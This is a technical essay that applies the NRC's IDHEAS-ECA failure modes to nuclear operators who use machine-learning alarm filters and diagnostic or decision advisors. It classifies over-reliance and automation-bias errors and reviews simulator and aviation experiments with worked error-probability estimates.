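# IDHEAS cognitive failure modes for operators who use machine-learning advice

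## Detection: noticing cues when a model flags or filters them

Human reliability analysis estimates how likely people are to fail at a task that matters for safety, and why. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published its own method, the *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, in 2022. It sorts human failures by the mental function that broke down: detection, understanding, decisionmaking, action execution or coordination between teams. Detection means noticing cues and gathering information, and its failure is labeled cognitive failure mode 1 (CFM1). The NRC designed the method for operators who read gauges, alarms and procedures. A learned advisor, a system trained on data that offers alerts or recommendations but leaves the action to the operator, changes which cues there are to notice.

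In one of the NRC's worked examples, a pressurized-water reactor has tripped and, unknown to the crew, the auxiliary feedwater system that should keep water in the steam generators is unavailable. Main feedwater is also unavailable, so the reactor has lost its normal way of shedding heat. The crew has to start "feed and bleed" cooling, which means pumping water into the reactor at high pressure and letting it out through relief valves. The cue is a water level below 27 percent in any three steam generators, or a pressure above 2,335 psig in the pressurizer. After the cue appears, the crew has 18 to 22 minutes to act and needs 8 to 11. The NRC staff put the probability of a detection failure at 0.003, because the procedure has operators track several competing signals, though fewer than seven. The example doesn't include a machine-learning advisor, but it can be used to examine the effect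 of adding one that reads the same data and either flags anomalies or filters the alarm list.

### The five steps, with an advisor in the room

IDHEAS-ECA divides detection into five steps, called processors and labeled D1 to D5. The NRC's earlier and more general volume, *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)*, explains each step and lists the observable ways it can fail. Neither volume treats machine-learning advice as a category, so the effects of that advice on each step are inferences from those descriptions.

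In D1, operators form a mental model of what to look for. IDHEAS-G stresses that detection is active even with alarms, because experienced operators expect certain alarms and those expectations guide where they look. A model that flags cues can weaken this habit. A crew that has learned to trust it on heat-removal problems may wait for the flag and never form its own picture of a failing heat sink, which matches the listed failure "detection is not initiated". A model that filters alarms can mislead operators who rely on their expectations, because they may take a short alarm list to mean the plant is quiet when the model has shortened the list.

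D2 is choosing sources of information and attending to them. A flagging advisor is most obviously useful here because it can direct an operator to the one gauge among hundreds that has begun to drift. But it is also another screen, and an operator can't watch the level indicators while watching it. When a model filters alarms, D2 also includes knowing that a full alarm list exists and opening it.

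D3 covers perceiving, recognizing and classifying. Seeing a flag is easier than following a slow trend, but the operator then has to classify the flag as well. Vigilance is the weak point because, according to IDHEAS-G, it declines after sustained mental work and after a long stretch with no signal, and an advisor that takes over routine monitoring makes those stretches longer. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a position paper from the Halden human-factors project in Norway, Bye (2026) asks whether people can still intervene after a long period of monitoring without acting. He suggests, as a "wild idea", having a language model randomly mix good and bad advice to keep operators alert. This would need a great deal of simulator work before anyone tried it on a live plant, but it does address the loss of vigilance.

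A machine-learning advisor changes verification (D4) more than any other detection step. An operator can check a flag against the gauge behind it, but when the model raises no flag, nothing prompts a check, so someone has to read the gauges on a schedule. Peer-checking loses much of its value if the second operator reads the same advisor screen. IDHEAS-ECA multiplies the detection error probability by 20 when a procedure has no step for verifying key parameters, and a plant that installs an advisor without rewriting its procedures could easily end up with that gap.

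D5 covers retaining, recording or passing on detected information. An advisor that logs its own flags prevents some clerical errors, such as marking the wrong item. But it may also lead each operator to assume that the others have seen a flag, so nobody tells the supervisor. If a filter removes alarms from the record as well as the display, the next shift will not see them either.

### Four ways to miss the low water level

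Three NRC rules determine how an analyst classifies a missed cue. CFM1 applies whenever the task requires detection, whatever the working conditions. Analysts assess each later failure mode assuming that the earlier functions succeeded, so for a failure of understanding (CFM2) they assume the crew detected the cue correctly. The factor "information availability and reliability," where an analyst would expect to score a missing or misleading signal, raises the error probability only for understanding and decisionmaking, not for detection.

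If the level falls below 27 percent, the advisor raises no flag, and the operators do not notice the gauges, the failure is CFM1. The information was on the panel, and the task required someone to see it. Over-reliance on the advisor explains the failure but does not change its category. However, the classification depends on what the analyst recorded as the cue. If the plant's procedure names the advisor's flag as the signal to begin, a flag that never comes is a missing cue, and the crew has not overlooked anything the procedure told it to watch.

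IDHEAS-ECA handles the timing of a late flag separately, as the chance that the time required exceeds the time available. If the crew does nothing until a flag arrives ten minutes after the gauges cross the limit, the 18 to 22 minutes available shrink to between 8 and 12, and the crew needs 8 to 11. The crew may then run out of time even if it detects, understands and acts without a mistake.

When a model raises so many false alerts that the crew ignores a true one, the failure mode depends on whether the operator read the alert. If the operator silenced it unread, detection failed, and the IDHEAS-G entry "key alarm not perceived" applies. If the operator read it but dismissed it because earlier alerts were false, the failure belongs to understanding, where the NRC lists "critical data dismissed" and the analyst can also score the advisor as an unreliable source. Simulator logs would not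 easily distinguish the two, since both end with a button press and no action, but eye tracking or a debrief might. Among the detection attributes, which are the adverse conditions that IDHEAS-ECA lists for this function, the closest are competing signals and poor salience against a crowded background, and neither covers a learned habit of disregarding alerts. Whether alert fatigue therefore needs its own failure mode is an open question.

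If the filter hides the low-level alarm in the feed-and-bleed case but the gauges still show the level, the crew can find the cue by looking. The procedure keeps the start criterion in force as a continuous step, and operators also monitor status trees for critical safety functions. A crew that does not look has therefore failed at detection. Conditions for detection are much worse, though. IDHEAS-ECA has an attribute for cues that no alarm announces and that personnel must actively search for, with a base error probability, or starting value, of 0.05 compared with the original 0.003.

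If the filter controls the whole display and the level appears nowhere, CFM1 does not fit, because the crew could not have detected the level. Missing information describes the problem better, but the method lists it ("key information is masked", "key indication is missing", each with a base probability of 0.2) only under understanding and decisionmaking. Those entries work if another cue, such as high pressurizer pressure, has already brought the crew into the task and they must then diagnose the problem without the level. If the hidden signal was the only cue, CFM2 does not fit either, since it presupposes a detected cue. It is cleaner to model the suppression as an equipment failure, as an analyst would model a dead sensor, and ask what the crew could do given that failure. IDHEAS-G does list one relevant detection failure, which is failing to recognize that a primary cue other than an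 alarm "is not available or misleading". It could cover the missing level reading if the crew had good reason to expect one and should have found its absence odd, but it does not cover a suppressed alarm.

Suppose the advisor correctly reports falling level in three steam generators and an operator takes it for a fault in one instrument. If he misread the words or the number, the failure is CFM1, which IDHEAS-G lists as "key alarm incorrectly perceived". If he could repeat the message accurately and still drew the wrong conclusion, it is CFM2. This test doesn't fully separate the two, because the NRC's description of D3 includes classifying a signal and recognizing its meaning. The IDHEAS-ECA guidance gives a workable boundary, which is that understanding begins where the operator has to combine several pieces of information. An operator who matches one flag to a known pattern is therefore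 still detecting, and moves into understanding when he weighs the flag against pressure, flow and a suspicion about the sensors.

### What one experiment shows

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports a study that answers only part of this question. Participants operated a simulated formaldehyde plant, and the researchers analysed data from 87 of the 92, who were mostly chemical engineering master's students and had a mean age of 25. The first of four groups had no support. The second had alarm rationalization, which filters out non-critical alarms. The third had that plus on-screen procedures, and the fourth had both plus an AI decision-support system that detects the fault early, warns of its consequences and lists recovery steps. All participants handled two simpler faults in a tank section and then a harder one, a cooling failure with a flood of alarms.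 During the cooling failure, they had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes.

Filtering made little difference in the simpler scenarios. In the flood scenario, fewer people in the filtered group made the key error of letting the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm (p = 0.034). That was one of nine measures tested for the scenario, so the result is only suggestive. The number of alarms that went off did not differ significantly between the groups, so any real gain probably came from which alarms people saw and how they handled them.

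Two other results from the flood are not clear evidence against filtering. The filtered group had a longer "response time", but for this scenario Amazu and colleagues define that measure as survival time, the last activity before the temperature spikes, so by that definition a longer time is better. They also report lower "accuracy" for the filtered group, but they compute accuracy as a squared error, where a larger number is worse, so it is unclear which group was more accurate.

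In both simpler scenarios, operators with AI support reacted and recovered faster than the third group. The p-values round to zero, but the tables don't show how much time was saved. These operators also faced fewer alarms, presumably because they stopped the fault before it spread. In the flood scenario, the only significant difference was that they acknowledged more alarms. Error rates did not differ significantly in any of the three scenarios.

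This experiment is weak evidence about CFM1. The AI system combined detection with diagnosis and instructions, so we cannot attribute a faster reaction to better noticing alone. More important, the experiment varied which tools each group had but not how good those tools were. No group had an advisor designed to miss the fault or raise false alarms, so the experiment provides no miss rate for the first three of the four cases. The participants were also students using the simulator for the first time, so they had no time to become complacent or tired of false alerts.

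### Is filtering worth the risk?

Alarm floods have troubled process industries for decades, and Bye points out that operators often read alarms as patterns to get an overview of the plant's state. Language models might be good at matching patterns across many messages, so he suggests an add-on that advises operators "in addition to their own analysis". But he says they also tend to make things up, so nobody can trust them completely. He is less worried about conventional machine learning, which engineers can to some extent validate as software that returns the same output for the same input. He also mentions miscalibrated trust, where users may believe a system that is wrong and doubt one that is right. A developer may be pleased with 94 percent correct answers, he notes, while nuclear process control works with failure rates "in the area of 10E-6".

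The NRC's own error probabilities allow a rough comparison. Treat Bye's 94 percent, purely for illustration, as the share of important cues that an advisor catches, and assume that the crew never misses a cue once the advisor has flagged it. In the feed-and-bleed example the crew alone misses the cue with probability 0.003. Let *r* be the share of occasions on which the crew leaves detection wholly to the advisor. The chance of a miss is then

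0.06 × [*r* + (1 − *r*) × 0.003],

which passes 0.003 when *r* reaches about 0.05. So an advisor that misses 6 percent of cues does harm once the crew stops looking for itself more than about one time in twenty. If the crew always keeps looking, the same advisor is a large improvement. Nearly everything depends on a quantity that the Amazu experiment did not set out to measure.

A filter helps more when many signals compete. IDHEAS-ECA puts the base probability of a detection failure at 0.3 when there are more than 20. If a filter cuts the number below seven but removes the crucial alarm 6 percent of the time, with no recovery, the chance of a miss falls to about 0.063, roughly a fifth of the unfiltered figure. With seven to eleven signals, the unfiltered probability is only 0.01, so the same filter makes a miss about six times as likely. These estimates depend on a borrowed figure of 6 percent,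 and the NRC's count includes parameters and types of information as well as alarms. They also assume that the filter errs as often on the crucial alarm as on any other. This assumption favors the filter, because plant history contains very few total losses of feedwater for a model to train on.

Even so, the comparison favours a filter that turns on only during an alarm flood and always lets operators open the full alarm list in one step. Bye notes that when an AI component runs in parallel with a traditional system, the safety claim can rest on the traditional system. For alarms, that means leaving the original list and gauges in place and keeping operators in the habit of reading them. The crew can then still find a suppressed alarm, and if they miss it, CFM1 remains a fair description of the failure.

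## Understanding: forming a diagnosis when a model proposes one

After noticing cues, a crew has to work out what they mean. IDHEAS calls this function understanding, and its failure is CFM2. The NRC illustrates understanding in IDHEAS-G with a steam generator tube rupture, in which reactor coolant leaks through a broken tube into the steam system. No single instrument indicates a rupture, so operators infer it from radiation in the steam and blowdown lines and from the water levels in the steam generators. The levels may not help, because at power an automatic control system keeps them in their normal band. A mismatch between feedwater and steam flow, or a rise in the charging flow that replaces lost coolant, may then be better evidence.

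A model trained on accident data can combine the same readings in seconds and display "tube rupture, 0.92", which gives the operators a finished conclusion next to the raw readings. The NRC staff acknowledge that the data entering this function may already contain some interpretation, but they are referring to the operator's own first impression, not to a model's output.

### Which steps a proposed diagnosis can replace

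IDHEAS-G divides understanding into five processors, U1 to U5, which operators repeat until they are satisfied with the result. As with detection, the effects of advice on each processor are inferences from the NRC's descriptions.

In U1, operators assess and select data. *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) presents a display that colors plant systems red, orange or yellow according to how much each contributed to the model's diagnosis. A crew can use the colors to find readings worth checking, but if it looks only at the colored systems, it leaves U1 to the model. The systems that contributed most to the diagnosis may not include the reading that would tell two accidents apart. For example, if a failed radiation monitor led the model to the wrong accident, the steam line might not be colored.

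U2 is selecting, adapting or developing a mental model. The NRC distinguishes the mental model, the operator's fairly stable knowledge of how the plant works, from the mental representation, the changing picture of the present situation that he builds with it. A proposed diagnosis gives him a picture of the situation before he has drawn on his knowledge of the plant. The order matters because a person's current frame filters out data that seem irrelevant, according to the account of sensemaking that the NRC takes from Klein and colleagues. An operator who starts from "loss of coolant accident" can easily dismiss a modest radiation reading in the steam line. Stein (2026) calls this effect hypothesis narrowing in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a paper about AI in the review of nuclear safety documents.

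In U3, operators integrate the data with the mental model to produce a diagnosis. The advisor can replace this step completely, and is often installed to do so. An operator who accepts the advisor's label has not integrated the data with the mental model.

U4, verifying and revising the result, is the crew's main protection against a wrong diagnosis from the model. Cho and Lee's display supports it with a table that shows, as true or false, whether the plant meets the entry conditions of the procedure for the diagnosed condition. It also marks sensors that appear faulty. But Cho and Lee acknowledge that the symptoms of different abnormal conditions overlap, so the entry conditions may all be true for a wrong diagnosis as well as for the right one. The display at first shows only the top result, and the operator has to select it to see the other candidates, so a hurried operator may never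 see the alternative that needs testing.

In U5, the operator passes the result on. As with peer-checking in detection, a supervisor who also sees the operator's diagnosis on the advisor's screen may count one opinion as two. The NRC staff expect team leaders to make sure the crew repeats the steps often enough, and a leader can judge that better if the operator mentions where the diagnosis came from. Adding a second person may not be enough, since Stein cites experiments in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that automation had failed to flag.

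### Adopting, rejecting and misreading a diagnosis

Suppose a tube has ruptured and the advisor displays "loss of coolant accident". If the crew accepts this wrong diagnosis, IDHEAS-G has a matching entry, a mental model "inappropriately preserved or confirmed when it should be rejected". The advisor was wrong, and the crew missed the error. It is better for the plant's risk model to treat these as separate events, because a single combined number would not show whether a better advisor or better training would help more.

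Suppose the advisor correctly displays "tube rupture" and the crew rejects it, perhaps because the steam generator levels look normal. IDHEAS-G also lists this failure, as a mental model rejected when it should have been kept. But CFM2 applies only if the crew ends up with a wrong diagnosis or none. If the crew goes on to find the rupture by itself, it has only lost time, which the method counts separately. A crew that rightly rejects bad advice can still fail by settling on a different wrong diagnosis.

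An operator can also trust the advisor to the right degree and still misread a correct output. The score beside the label is the part most likely to be misread. For example, a model might be trained on equal numbers of two accidents, one of which is ten times as common in real plants as the other. Suppose it gives the rarer accident a score of 0.9, which is accurate for the training mix. In a real plant, the odds fall by a factor of ten, from 9:1 to 0.9:1, so the probability of the rarer accident is about 0.47. An operator who reads the score as "90 percent certain" would overestimate that probability by nearly a factor of two.

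A model's limited scope causes a similar error. Many diagnostic models sort plant data into a fixed list of events, and Cho and Lee warn that they may behave unpredictably outside their training data. A model that has learned seven accidents and must divide a total score of 1 among them can give one of the seven a high score when an eighth is under way. The label may be the best fit among the seven, but an operator who doesn't know about the list will take it as ruling out everything else.

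IDHEAS-G covers both misreadings only loosely, under an entry for inadequate or inaccurate evaluation of data. They deserve a separate note in an analysis because the remedy is different. Operators need to learn what the number measures, and telling them to be more skeptical will not teach them that.

### Testing the rule that the cues were detected

CFM2, failure of understanding, applies only when the operator has detected the cue correctly. An operator who reads "loss of coolant accident" off the screen without error meets that condition, even though the model's label is wrong. His error was believing the label, so the rule rightly classifies it as a failure of understanding.

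The classification is less obvious if the operator never looked past the label, because his failure to read the steam-line radiation could be called a missed cue. Under the NRC's guidance on boundaries, a search for more information counts as understanding when operators have correctly acquired the first pieces of information but still can't explain the situation. Skipping the radiation reading is then a failure in U1 or U4. If the procedure names that reading as a cue the crew must check, skipping it is CFM1, whatever the advisor displayed.

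The guidance leaves a gap, because it describes operators who know that they don't yet understand. An operator who sees a confident label may think he already understands and never start the search. CFM2 still fits this case better than CFM1, but an analyst who looks only for signs of confusion, such as hesitation or repeated checks, will not find any.

The guidance also says that CFM2 is not applicable "if no integration is required for the critical task", meaning a task whose failure makes the whole action fail. If a plant rewrites its procedure so that the crew enters whichever recovery procedure the advisor names, the crew no longer has to integrate information, and an analyst who follows the rule literally will drop CFM2. The calculated human error probability then falls, although nobody has shown that misdiagnosis has become less likely. The analysis is sound only if the analyst adds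 the advisor's misdiagnosis to the risk model as an equipment failure. If the procedure also tells the crew to confirm the diagnosis, CFM2 applies again, because confirming a diagnosis requires integration.

### When the crew and the advisor disagree

IDHEAS-ECA lists "diagnose problems and resolve conflicts in information" among the activities that require understanding. The obvious case is two instruments that disagree. Extending the activity to a crew whose belief conflicts with the displayed advice is a modest inference, since the advice is information about the plant and the crew has to explain why it doesn't match the rest of the information.

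A conflict with an advisor differs from a conflict between gauges because two separate radiation monitors provide largely independent evidence, while the crew and the model may be reading the same instruments. When the crew and the model agree, the agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because a bad sensor can mislead both. When they disagree, the crew can ask whether the model uses a reading that they overlooked, or whether they have information that the model lacks, such as a valve that a maintenance team left open that morning. Counting the sources that favor each diagnosis won't resolve the disagreement, so the crew needs an observation that would look different under the two diagnoses. For example, radiation on the steam side would distinguish a tube rupture from a leak inside the containment building.

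The NRC warns that people in extreme heat or cold may stop assessing a situation early because they are unwilling to gather the data needed to reconcile a conflict. A plausible diagnosis from a model gives them another, more comfortable reason to stop.

The conflict is still classified under understanding if two operators in the same control room take different sides, because CFM5 in IDHEAS-ECA covers only coordination between separate teams. It is classified under decisionmaking when the crew understands the situation correctly, including what remains uncertain, and has to choose what to do.

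### Experiments with diagnostic advice

The most directly relevant nuclear experiment is a small one reported in *Insights from Human Performance Experiments Integrating Operator Support Systems in Emergency Situations* (Kang and Lee, 2024). It tested the Emergency Guidance Intelligent System (EGIS), which guides operators through the first response to a reactor trip and then shows them a neural network's diagnosis. Of the 17 participants, all nuclear engineering students, nine used paper procedures and eight used EGIS on a simulator.

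Two of the nine students using paper procedures misdiagnosed the accident, and none of the eight using EGIS did. This is weak evidence of a benefit. If two errors had fallen at random among the 17 students, both would have been in the paper group about a quarter of the time. Zero errors in eight attempts is also compatible with a true error rate of up to 31 percent, at 95 percent confidence. EGIS users were much faster, averaging 2 minutes 47 seconds for the initial response against 15 minutes 21 seconds on paper. But EGIS hides procedure steps that need no action, and it shows its diagnosis only after the initial actions are complete, so much of the saved time probably came from the shorter procedure.

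Kang and Lee do not report the neural network's accuracy, and they did not deliberately give any participant a wrong diagnosis. Participants worried that their overall awareness of the plant could decline. Kang and Lee respond that lower awareness may not matter much in the first phase "if the diagnostic results are reliable", but their experiment did not test whether they were reliable.

*Conceptual design of dynamic emergency operating procedural system for NPPs* (Kang and Lee, 2026) reports a pilot of the later version of EGIS. Seven graduate students each handled the same loss-of-coolant accident once with paper procedures and once with EGIS. Mean completion time fell from 24 minutes 8 seconds on paper to 12 minutes 30 seconds with EGIS (p = 0.0017), though practice may explain part of the gain, since everyone met the same accident twice. The students made eight errors on paper, including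 one misdiagnosis, and none with EGIS. A single student made five of the eight errors.

The error rates of 3.175 percent on paper and zero with EGIS are not comparable because they cover different tasks. The paper procedure contained 36 tasks. Kang and Lee excluded three diagnostic tasks from the EGIS count because they assumed an AI module would perform them, and another 27 because they could not observe them. On the six tasks counted in both conditions, the students made two errors in 42 attempts on paper and none in 42 with EGIS. The EGIS count excludes diagnosis, so the pilot gives no error probability for CFM2 with advice. The pilot also did not test wrong advice, because its design assumes a reliable diagnosis. Excluding diagnosis matches the literal reading of the NRC's rule, which removes diagnosis from the human analysis once a machine performs it.

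Earlier experiments used expert systems, which apply rules that people wrote and do not learn from data. In 1991 researchers at the Halden project gave plant operators one such system, DISKET, on a full-scope simulator. *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System* reports that their diagnoses improved. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) summarizes another experiment, in which 32 graduate students made fewer wrong decisions and reported less mental workload when a system identified the appropriate abnormal operating procedure. Licensed crews are harder to recruit, and in *Computerized operator support system and human performance*, Grelle, Lew and colleagues (2017) assessed a fault-detecting aid with only two crews, too few to estimate an error rate.

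Studies of this kind are easy to confuse with studies of models alone. Najar and Wang (2026), in *Explainable AI Models for Enhancing Operator Reliability During Reactor Design-Based Accidents*, trained accident classifiers on radionuclide data and reported the classifiers' accuracy and computing time. An analyst cannot tell from these results whether an operator would diagnose better using the classifiers.

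### What people do with wrong advice

A simple formula shows what the EGIS experiments leave open. Let *q* be the share of accidents in which the advisor is wrong, *a* the probability that the crew ends with a wrong diagnosis when the advice is wrong, and *b* the same probability when the advice is right. The overall chance of a wrong diagnosis is

*q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *b*.

The 2024 experiment compared crews without advice to crews whose advice was presumably right, so at best it gives an estimate of *b*. Whether crews adopt a wrong diagnosis depends on *a*, and the evidence on *a* comes from other fields.

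*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) reports an experiment in which people assessed a trajectory together with an AI partner. In the second phase, the researchers cut the AI's accuracy from 100 to 60 percent. Participants were biased toward agreeing with the AI, particularly when it was wrong. Giving them more context about the situation reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. This experiment is the closest parallel to a control-room conflict between crew and advisor, although the task was far simpler than diagnosing a reactor.

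An experiment with radiologists, described by Inside Precision Medicine, shows how large the effect can be. The radiologists sorted mammograms into standard categories after seeing a suggestion from a purported AI system. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category in almost 80 percent of cases when the suggestion was right and in fewer than 20 percent when it was wrong. For radiologists with more than 15 years of experience on average, accuracy fell from 82 to 45.5 percent. Some of that drop may reflect harder images in the wrong-advice cases, but a drop that large is difficult to explain without deference to the advice.

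Stein also collects figures from medicine. In several controlled studies, clinicians changed a correct answer to an incorrect one after automated guidance in 6 to 11 percent of cases. This measure is especially useful for CFM2 because the clinicians abandoned a correct diagnosis they had already made. In a larger study with written patient cases, accurate AI advice raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding explanations to the biased advice made no significant difference.

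Those last figures give a rough break-even point. If right advice gains *g* points and wrong advice loses *l*, the advisor helps on average as long as it is wrong in less than *g*/(*g* + *l*) of cases. With a loss of 11.3 points, that threshold is 20 percent for the smaller gain and 28 percent for the larger. A diagnostic model that is wrong in a few percent of cases would be well below either threshold. But a plant's risk depends on a few rare accidents, not on the average over all cases. If the model's errors concentrate in those accidents, as an alarm filter's might, it could be wrong in far more than 28 percent of them.

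None of these numbers transfers directly to a control room. Licensed operators train on simulators, work in teams and follow written diagnostic procedures, which may make them harder to mislead than a radiologist reading alone. But they also face more time pressure and almost never see real accidents. Asking operators how they would react is unlikely to show how easily they are misled. Stein describes a cockpit simulation in which pilots said beforehand that they would not shut down an engine on a false automated alert, then did so when the alert came. This is a problem for human reliability analysis, which has often relied on expert judgment for error probabilities, as the NRC acknowledges.

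A direct measurement would not need new equipment. Researchers could run tube ruptures on the simulator that Kang and Lee used, have the advisor display the wrong accident in a minority of runs, and record each crew's own diagnosis before and after it sees the label. The runs with wrong labels would give *a*, and the earlier diagnoses would show whether a crew abandoned a correct diagnosis or never had one. The participants should be licensed operators if possible, since results from students may not apply to them. Park, Kim and colleagues have already set out to compare the two groups on that simulator in *An Experimental Analysis on the CNS Simulator Comparing Human Performance*.

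## Decisionmaking: choosing a response when a model recommends one

When a crew knows what is wrong, it has to choose what to do. IDHEAS calls this function decisionmaking and labels its failure CFM3. The decisions range from approving or rejecting an action named in a procedure to making a new plan for a situation that no procedure covers. The feed-and-bleed decision can be difficult even though the procedure names the cue for starting, because the released coolant can contaminate the containment building and keep the plant shut for a long cleanup. A supervisor who believes that a feedwater pump is nearly repaired therefore has a reason to wait.

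At this point an advisor might display "start feed and bleed now", or it might display "restore main feedwater first, 80 percent chance of success within ten minutes". Without an advisor, an analyst might leave CFM3 out of this task, because the NRC reserves it for "making decisions under uncertainty or developing plans" and the procedure seems to leave nothing uncertain. The second message gives the crew a choice, so installing an advisor can add this failure mode to the task.

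### What a recommendation does to the six steps

The NRC divides decisionmaking into six processors, DM1 to DM6, and the effects of advice on them are again inferences.

DM1 is adapting the infrastructure of decisionmaking, meaning who decides, how information reaches them and who approves. In a control room, the plant settles this in advance. The shift supervisor manages the goals, makes the choice and authorizes it according to procedures, and the other operators assist. A model that recommends responses has no role in this arrangement until the plant assigns it one. If an operator reads a recommendation aloud, the supervisor may mistake it for the operator's own proposal, and it may be unclear who has the authority to reject it.

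In DM2, the crew manages goals and decision criteria. When a model recommends the response, its designers have often set these already. The control-room advisor in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* relies partly on a dynamic influence diagram, a graph that links decisions to their likely consequences and scores the outcomes with utility functions. In a similar advisor for feed and bleed, whoever set the scores would have decided how much a contaminated containment building counts against a higher chance of core damage, and the crew would see only the highest-scoring action.

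DM3 covers acquiring and selecting data for the decision, which differ from the data needed for a diagnosis. To decide whether to wait for the pump, the supervisor needs to know what the repair team has found, but the model may not have access to a phone call from the pump room. The NRC warns of confirmation bias in decisionmaking, and a crew that starts from a recommendation can easily gather only the facts that support it.

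DM4 covers the decision itself. When a model recommends a strategy, the operator decides whether to accept it instead of choosing among several. IDHEAS-G also describes anchoring, in which people favor the first option they see, and the model's recommendation will often be the first.

A recommendation shortens DM5 (simulating or evaluating the decision) more than any other step. According to IDHEAS-G, experienced decisionmakers consider the most typical solution first, imagine carrying it out, and then adopt, change or drop it. People who think of an option themselves have usually begun to imagine carrying it out. A recommendation arrives complete, so nothing forces the crew to ask how the plant will respond. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), a paper on AI-assisted decisions, reports that pilots said they would not trust an AI blindly but also rejected reviewing every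 recommendation. Both positions are reasonable, but a crew that held both would usually skip DM5.

Procedures shorten DM5 too, since a crew that follows a written step doesn't simulate it from scratch. But engineers evaluated the procedure in advance and the crew has practised it, whereas nobody has evaluated the advice a model produces for the particular combination of failures the crew is facing.

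The evaluation missing from the message about main feedwater is short. If the crew waits ten minutes and the pump doesn't start, 8 to 12 minutes remain for an action that needs 8 to 11. If every value in those ranges is equally likely, the crew runs out of time in about 38 percent of such cases. Given a 20 percent chance that the pump stays down, a crew that waits has a probability of about 0.075 of starting too late, while a crew that starts at once has no timing risk. The 0.075 is somewhat high, because a crew that has already made its diagnosis needs less than the full 8 to 11 minutes. But it is 25 times the probability the NRC staff assigned to missing the cue, and "80 percent chance of success" doesn't convey it.

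DM6 covers communicating and authorizing the decision. If everyone sees the recommendation at once, the crew may begin to act on it before the supervisor approves it. A supervisor who decides against the advice may feel obliged to justify that decision or call a manager first.

### Wrong diagnosis or wrong choice

CFM3 applies only when the crew understood the situation correctly, so an analyst has to consider more than the crew's visible behavior. A crew that follows bad advice acts in much the same way whichever cognitive function failed.

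Suppose the advisor attributes the low levels to faulty instruments and recommends normal recovery from the reactor trip. The crew believes it and doesn't start feed and bleed. Normal recovery is a sensible choice given that belief, so the failure is one of understanding (CFM2). Adding a failure of decisionmaking (CFM3) would count the same error twice.

Suppose the crew knows that the reactor has lost its heat sink, and the advisor recommends waiting for main feedwater. The supervisor agrees because waiting would keep the containment building clean. The crew has understood the plant's condition, but the supervisor has accepted a poor trade-off by putting a clean building ahead of cooling the core. This is a CFM3 failure, and IDHEAS-G lists it as "choose inappropriate strategy or options".

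The case is harder to classify if the 80 percent estimate is wrong. The NRC counts predictions about how a situation will develop as understanding but places the evaluation of a decision's effects in DM5, so a forecast about the pump could belong to either. One workable test is whether the crew would hold the mistaken belief whichever option it chose. It would hold a false belief about the pump either way, so that error is CFM2. Failing to ask what happens if the pump doesn't start is CFM3, even if the 80 percent estimate is accurate.

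A crew can also reach the right diagnosis, receive a recommendation that contradicts it, and follow the recommendation anyway. The failure is CFM2 if the advice led the crew to abandon its diagnosis, and CFM3 if the crew still believed its diagnosis but deferred to the advisor. Interviews afterwards may not show which failure occurred. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots in computerized cockpits were likely to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared. A recording of what the crew said at the time is better evidence.

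### Rejecting or stalling good advice

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. For a plant's risk model, under-reliance matters only when it leaves the crew without a successful response in time. For example, a crew has not failed if it ignores the model's advice and starts feed and bleed because the procedure calls for it.

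A supervisor may override the advisor when it correctly displays "start feed and bleed now". If the supervisor understands the situation but chooses to keep working on the pump, the failure is CFM3, for the same reason as when the advisor suggested the delay. If the supervisor thinks the level readings are false, the failure is CFM2. IDHEAS-G also has an entry for a decision to "interfere or override automatic or passive safety-critical systems". That entry covers equipment that acts by itself, so rejecting a recommendation doesn't belong there unless the crew then switches such equipment off.

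Delay is harder to classify because IDHEAS-G lists "decision delayed in authorization" as a failure of DM6, while IDHEAS-ECA also accounts for lost time in a separate probability, Pt. If crews routinely spend four minutes checking advice, those minutes are part of the time required and belong in Pt. If one supervisor withholds approval for no good reason, the delay is a decisionmaking failure. An analyst who counts the same minutes in both places overstates the risk.

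Whether a confirmation is needless depends on the time available. In the feed-and-bleed example, the crew can lose up to 7 minutes and still finish in the worst case, but if it loses more than 14 minutes, it fails even in the best case. A two-minute call to confirm the pump's condition fits within the 7-minute margin, so it does no harm even if it proves unnecessary. Asking a second engineer, for the same reason, to spend 12 minutes rerunning the advisor's analysis could lead to core damage.

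### Where automation bias was first measured

The classic experiments on following automated advice come from aviation. During the 1990s, Linda Skitka of the University of Illinois at Chicago, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues studied what they called automation bias. They distinguished omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the aid did not report it, from commission errors, in which people follow a wrong directive without checking it or despite contrary evidence. Omission errors mostly concern detection, while commission errors can involve CFM2 or CFM3.

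Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published their best-known experiment in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), and *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes it in detail. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half also had an aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges never were. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong directive on another six.

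The students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, or 65 percent. Only one student followed none, and 23 percent followed all six. The students thought the aid gave correct directives about 82 percent of the time, but the true figure was 94 percent, so excessive confidence in the aid does not explain this result. They followed the wrong directives even though they knew that the gauges were the better source.

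When the aid was silent, students using it missed 41 percent of the events, while students without an aid missed 3 percent. For the students with the aid, *r*, the share of full reliance in the feed-and-bleed estimate for detection, is about 0.4, eight times the break-even value.

The aid still helped overall. On the 88 events that it handled correctly, students with the aid averaged 83.0 correct responses and unaided students 71.9. Over all 100 events, the averages were 88.7 and 83.7. The abstract of the 1999 paper says that the unaided students did better, but that is true only of the events that the aid got wrong. If every event counts equally, these figures imply that the aid improved overall performance as long as it failed on fewer than about one event in five. The aid did not make the work feel easier. Its users were also no better at the joystick task, so it had not freed attention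 for other tasks.

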